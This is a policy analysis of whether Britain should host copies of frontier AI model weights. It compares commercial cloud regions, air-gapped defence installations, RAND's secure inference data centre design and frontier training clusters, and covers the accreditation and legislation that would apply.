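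Britain could ask for a similar arrangement for those weights. An American agency would inspect the Indiana site and tell British officials which attackers the site was built to stop, when the agency last tested it and which serious faults remained. But the United States may have no agency ready to do this. Rasser (2026) argued in July, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, that the country had no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models.

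The White House has since developed a framework for reviewing the models but had not published it by September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release. British officials could request a confidential copy. If the framework covers only what the models can do, they would need to negotiate data centre inspections separately, and the sites' owners would also have to agree.

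## Hosting weights in Britain so that they can be accredited

If Example AI's parent sent a copy of its weights to a building in Britain, an assessor could check the guards, open the racks and test the building's connection to the London office from both ends.

Moving the weights to Britain would not bring an ordinary commercial model under facility security clearance (FSC). But a version the company adapted under a SECRET contract could qualify, and a voluntary scheme could cover any copy.

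The British copy of the weights could be held in a commercial cloud region, an isolated installation for defence or intelligence users, or a cluster large enough to train frontier models.

### A commercial cloud region

Cloud companies already run some Claude, GPT and Gemini models in Britain, so this option needs the least new construction. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, reports that the data centre company Nebius has committed about £1.7 billion to expand its British AI capacity to 65 megawatts (MW) by 2027. BT Group and Nscale are also building AI data centres at three existing BT sites.

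Holding one copy of the weights takes little hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 25 chips could hold a 2-terabyte model, though handling users' requests would take more. A few racks in a locked room might be enough, and the assessor could concentrate on that room.

The AI company would still have to trust the cloud company's technicians or find a way to keep the weights from them. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights from them. In a design by Nvidia, the AI company delivers its model fully encrypted. It lets the machines decrypt the weights, inside a protected part of the system, only after it receives proof that the machines have genuine hardware and approved software. The customer controls which data goes in and where the answers go.

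RAND's 2024 report on model weights strongly recommends this technology for SL4 and SL5, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. But current chips depend partly on the host computer, so the protection is incomplete.

It also lets the AI company shut the model off. If the company refuses to release the key when the machines next restart, the encrypted copy in Britain is useless. The company can also tell the cloud provider to stop offering the model. When the American directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models disappeared from the major clouds too, including Amazon's, according to Hazell. A copy in a London cloud region would give an assessor something to inspect, but it would do little to keep the service running in a similar dispute.

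### An isolated installation for defence or intelligence

The Ministry of Defence has already bought a system of this kind. In September 2025 it signed a £400 million deal with Google Cloud, largely to modernise how Britain and the United States share classified information, according to Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security*. The system is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to the internet or Google's ordinary cloud. Google Cloud (2025) promised that the ministry's critical data would stay on British territory under the ministry's direct control, and that the ministry could use Google's AI tools on the platform.

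Google does not appear to have published the system's location, its computing capacity or which models it will run, but the product can run a capable model. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reports that an October update lets defence and intelligence users search their own text, audio and video with Gemini without moving the data outside the isolated system, so the Gemini weights must be inside it too. If the ministry uses this feature, a British installation built for classified work will hold a copy of a Gemini model.

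Governments can accredit such systems. According to Google Cloud, the American government has authorised the same product for Top Secret work and at Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for cloud systems that hold Secret information. A British assessor could use the American test results but would still have to check the British building, its staff and how Google had set up the equipment.

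FSC may not be the right form of approval, because it applies to company sites. If the machines are in a ministry building, the ministry would approve them under its own rules. If they are in a building that Google owns or rents, the site would need FSC, and the ministry could sponsor it. The contract would supply the classified work that Example AI lacks.

An isolated copy would also be harder to switch off from California, because the company would have no connection to it. The company could stop sending updates, but users would still have the old model, provided that the machines could decrypt it without fetching a key from the company. However, each new version has to arrive on physical media and pass security checks, so the installation's model will often be older than the one on sale to the public.

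### RAND's design for a secure inference data centre

An air gap keeps out an attacker who has only an internet connection, but not a technician with a hidden drive or a back door built into the equipment before delivery. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more secure data centre, which would run finished models at SL5 but not train new ones. The design relies on one-way links, strict partitioning and mathematical proofs that the most important components work as intended.

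The one-way links are called data diodes. A typical diode has a light source at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end, with nothing that could carry a signal back. Since a model has to receive questions and send answers, the building would need at least one diode in each direction. An attacker who smuggled a harmful instruction in with a question could get data out only through the outgoing link, where the operator could check it.

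A diode controls the direction of the data but not the amount, so the outgoing link would also need an outbound limit.

Partitioning divides the system into separate areas, with strict rules about what can pass between them. For example, the machines that receive users' questions might have no access to the encryption keys for the weights. An attacker who took over those machines would still have to break through another barrier to reach the weights.

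An attacker would naturally look for mistakes in the rules for passing data between areas. RAND wants engineers to verify these rules formally, which means proving mathematically that they always meet a written specification. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries a limited number of inputs, a proof covers all of them. But proofs become much harder as software grows, so RAND proposes purpose-built components with as few features as possible, and follows this approach from the first concept down to the circuits. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, so if the specification leaves out stray radio signals, for instance, a component could pass and still leak secrets by radio.

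These measures would make the building awkward to use, because it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. An intelligence analyst could ask the model about a set of documents, but a model that needed to browse the internet or test newly written software would be much less useful there. The researcher in King's Cross, who changes her code several times a day, could hardly work there. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

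RAND says that builders could construct such a centre today with proven technology. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new design covers a much smaller task and gives up a good deal of convenience. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so the claim still needs to be tested in a real building. Britain would be a reasonable place to try a small one, because a centre for a few hundred government users would need far less electricity than a training cluster.

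### A cluster large enough for frontier training

Britain does not have a frontier training cluster, and its most prominent AI building projects have run into trouble.

OpenAI planned a project called Stargate UK with Nscale and Nvidia. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, it would consider using up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later, across several sites. The only site it named was Cobalt Park in north-east England, which now has about 35 MW of data centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly. Even this project was mainly for running models. TechRound reports that OpenAI wanted its models to run on local machines for public services, finance, research and national security.

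OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Stan (2026) later reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited one of the main sites before announcing the project. An assessor should therefore treat a company's announcements about British sites as plans until there is a building to inspect.

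The more basic problem at Nscale's £2 billion site at Loughton in Essex is electricity. The site was supposed to open in early 2027 with 50 MW of computing, and might later have grown to 90 MW (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Grid officials then told Nscale that they did not expect to supply it until the 2030s. Microsoft withdrew in October, which left Loughton without its only publicly announced customer (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Nscale says it is still committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power.

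A day after Microsoft withdrew, Koopman reported that Nscale was negotiating to supply Anthropic with another 460 MW in West Virginia, about five times the most that Loughton might provide.

Britain's main public AI supercomputer in operation is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,400 Nvidia superchips. Start-ups already run models on it, and the AI Security Institute used it for a joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Nothing in Hazell's account of the study indicates that Anthropic put Claude's weights on the machine. The government also plans a £750 million AI supercomputer for 2030.

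Larger sites could come from the AI Growth Zones. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), describes five zones that could each support data centres of more than 500 MW. Developers there get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. But the zones are areas where the government wants companies to build, and their potential capacity does not mean that working chips are in place.

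| Site or plan | Owner or operator | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated cloud for the Ministry of Defence | Google supplies it; the ministry controls the data | Not published | Contract signed in September 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | University of Bristol | 5,400 superchips | Running |
| Stargate UK | Nscale, with OpenAI as the user | 8,000 chips at first, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused in April 2026 |
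| Loughton, Essex | Nscale | 50 MW, perhaps 90 MW later | Waiting for power; Microsoft has withdrawn |
| Three BT sites | BT and Nscale | Not stated | Under development |
| Nebius expansion | Nebius | 65 MW in total | Planned for 2027 |
| National AI supercomputer | British government | Not stated; £750 million budget | Planned for 2030 |
| Five AI Growth Zones | Various developers | Each could support more than 500 MW | Designated for development |
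| New Carlisle, Indiana, for comparison | Amazon | 1,037 MW | Running |

New Carlisle has about 21 times the power planned for Loughton's first stage, and about half the power of all British data centres combined. Isambard-AI is further behind. Colossus 1 already had roughly 37 times its computing capacity in February 2025, given that each Isambard-AI superchip contains one chip from the H100 generation.

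A company might still be able to train an advanced model in Britain, since one training run rarely needs a whole site and better methods keep reducing the computing required. But if the chips were equally efficient, a job that took all of New Carlisle ten days would take Loughton's first stage about seven months. A company competing to release the next model would have little reason to accept that delay.

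Electricity would also cost more. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank cited by Clark and colleagues, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) concluded that Britain lacks the money, land and energy to compete in frontier training and should instead build enough computing capacity to use AI widely. OpenAI's pause and the delay at Loughton have since made that advice look sound.

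The delays help security in one way, because Loughton's owner still has time to plan for sealed rooms and shielding. The existing BT sites may be harder to adapt.

Nscale is a British company, but it could still be subject to foreign influence. According to Patrizio, Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of its contracts, and it has filed for a stock market listing in the United States. If Nscale wanted FSC, officials would need to look at who bought its shares and how much power its main customers had over it.

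### The rules for British data centres

Data centres have been part of Britain's critical national infrastructure since September 2024, alongside services such as energy and water. The status recognises how much the country depends on them, but it does not mean that an official has approved a particular building to hold secrets or that FSC's tests of directors, staff and foreign ownership apply.

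The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add legal duties, but Parliament has not yet passed it. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Under the bill, a data centre operator would have to report a serious incident to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning about it, and send them a fuller report within 72 hours. The operator would also have to find out which customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them what had happened and keep them informed.

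The bill would also cover significant incidents that affect a system's security without interrupting the service. That matters for model weights because a thief can copy them without stopping the model. If Example AI's parent rented space in a British data centre and someone broke into its servers, the operator might have to warn the company even if customers noticed nothing. But the operator can report only what it knows about, and if the AI company runs its own servers, the operator may not see a theft through an employee's login.

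Ministers have added to the bill as it has gone through Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government also proposed to limit international sharing of information to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, so British officials could still share information with American agencies. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) had reported in August that ministers were considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers. If it became law, the ban could affect the equipment in a data centre.

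The House of Lords National Resilience Committee said in November that the bill did not introduce the security standards the country needed (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee wanted wider regulation, and regulators with enough resources to enforce it.

| | FSC | Critical infrastructure status | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, if passed |
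|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Protect classified government assets | Recognise services the country depends on | Make important digital services more secure and reliable |
| What it applies to | One named company site with a sponsor | Data centres as a sector | Data centre operators and certain other technology providers |
| Approval before work starts | Yes, for that site | No | No equivalent approval of a site to hold secrets |
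| Foreign ownership | Officials check it | No FSC-style check | No FSC-style check |
| Commercial weights | Not ordinarily covered | No specific protection | Covered indirectly, through the security of the service |

A data centre could therefore comply with the bill and still be unsuitable for SECRET material. An AI company could also keep its weights very securely in a British building that had no FSC. A sponsor should not accept compliance with one set of rules as proof of compliance with the other.

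### Whether a British copy would be worth having

The clearest benefit of hosting weights in Britain is inspection. Officials could test the outbound limit from inside the data centre, look for exemptions from the login rules and talk to the technicians. They would learn how well the company protected that copy. They might also learn something about its American sites if those used the same software and procedures, though the buildings and staff would be different.

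A British copy could also help if Britain lost access to American services. The Tony Blair Institute argues that some data on national security, health and finance may be too sensitive to send abroad, and that essential services need local control. An isolated installation could meet both needs. A cloud region would keep the data in Britain but, as the June withdrawal showed, might not keep the model available.

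However, every extra copy gives a thief another place to try. Suppose a foreign state has a 10% chance each year of stealing a model from its American sites and a 2% chance of stealing it from a better-protected British one. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of theft rises to 11.8%. Better British security can make the increase smaller, but only removing American copies or protecting them better could bring the total below 10%. The company is unlikely to remove copies that it needs for research and American customers.

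The British site might also be less secure than the American ones. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them, and that sending weights abroad adds risks from local employees, data centre operators and foreign states. An American official could reasonably see a new site in Essex as adding these risks. FAI also expects data centres that concentrate valuable weights and methods to attract capable states and insiders.

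The company may need American permission to send the weights if the Commerce Department brings back controls like those of June 2026. But the same article by elsiejang1 also describes a US government plan to promote exports of American chips, models and software to allied countries, with American cloud companies running the data centres. Under that policy, officials might readily approve a copy in an Amazon building in London but hesitate over one that the Ministry of Defence could use without the company's help. The second copy would be more useful to Britain in a dispute, so the American government might want conditions on it.

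Britain could avoid some of this dependence by using models whose weights belong to British companies. Hazell reports that one such company, Cosine, is training a coding model for delivery in late 2026, with input from banks and defence companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) reports that on 2 December the government announced the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies. British models could give a department an alternative during a dispute, but they would not protect the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini.

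A British copy of the weights would help the London researchers only if the company let them use it for research. If Example AI's parent put a copy in a British cluster, the researchers could work on that model without a connection across the Atlantic. But the latest checkpoints would still come from Indiana, and researchers who wanted to compare their results with the newest model would keep asking for access to the American cluster. The company would then have to secure the connections to both clusters.

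A British copy therefore makes most sense for a department that needs a particular model for classified work and can accept an older version. The department should choose an isolated installation and test it, including a complete restart, with the outside connections unplugged. It cannot rely on a copy that needs a key from California to restart.
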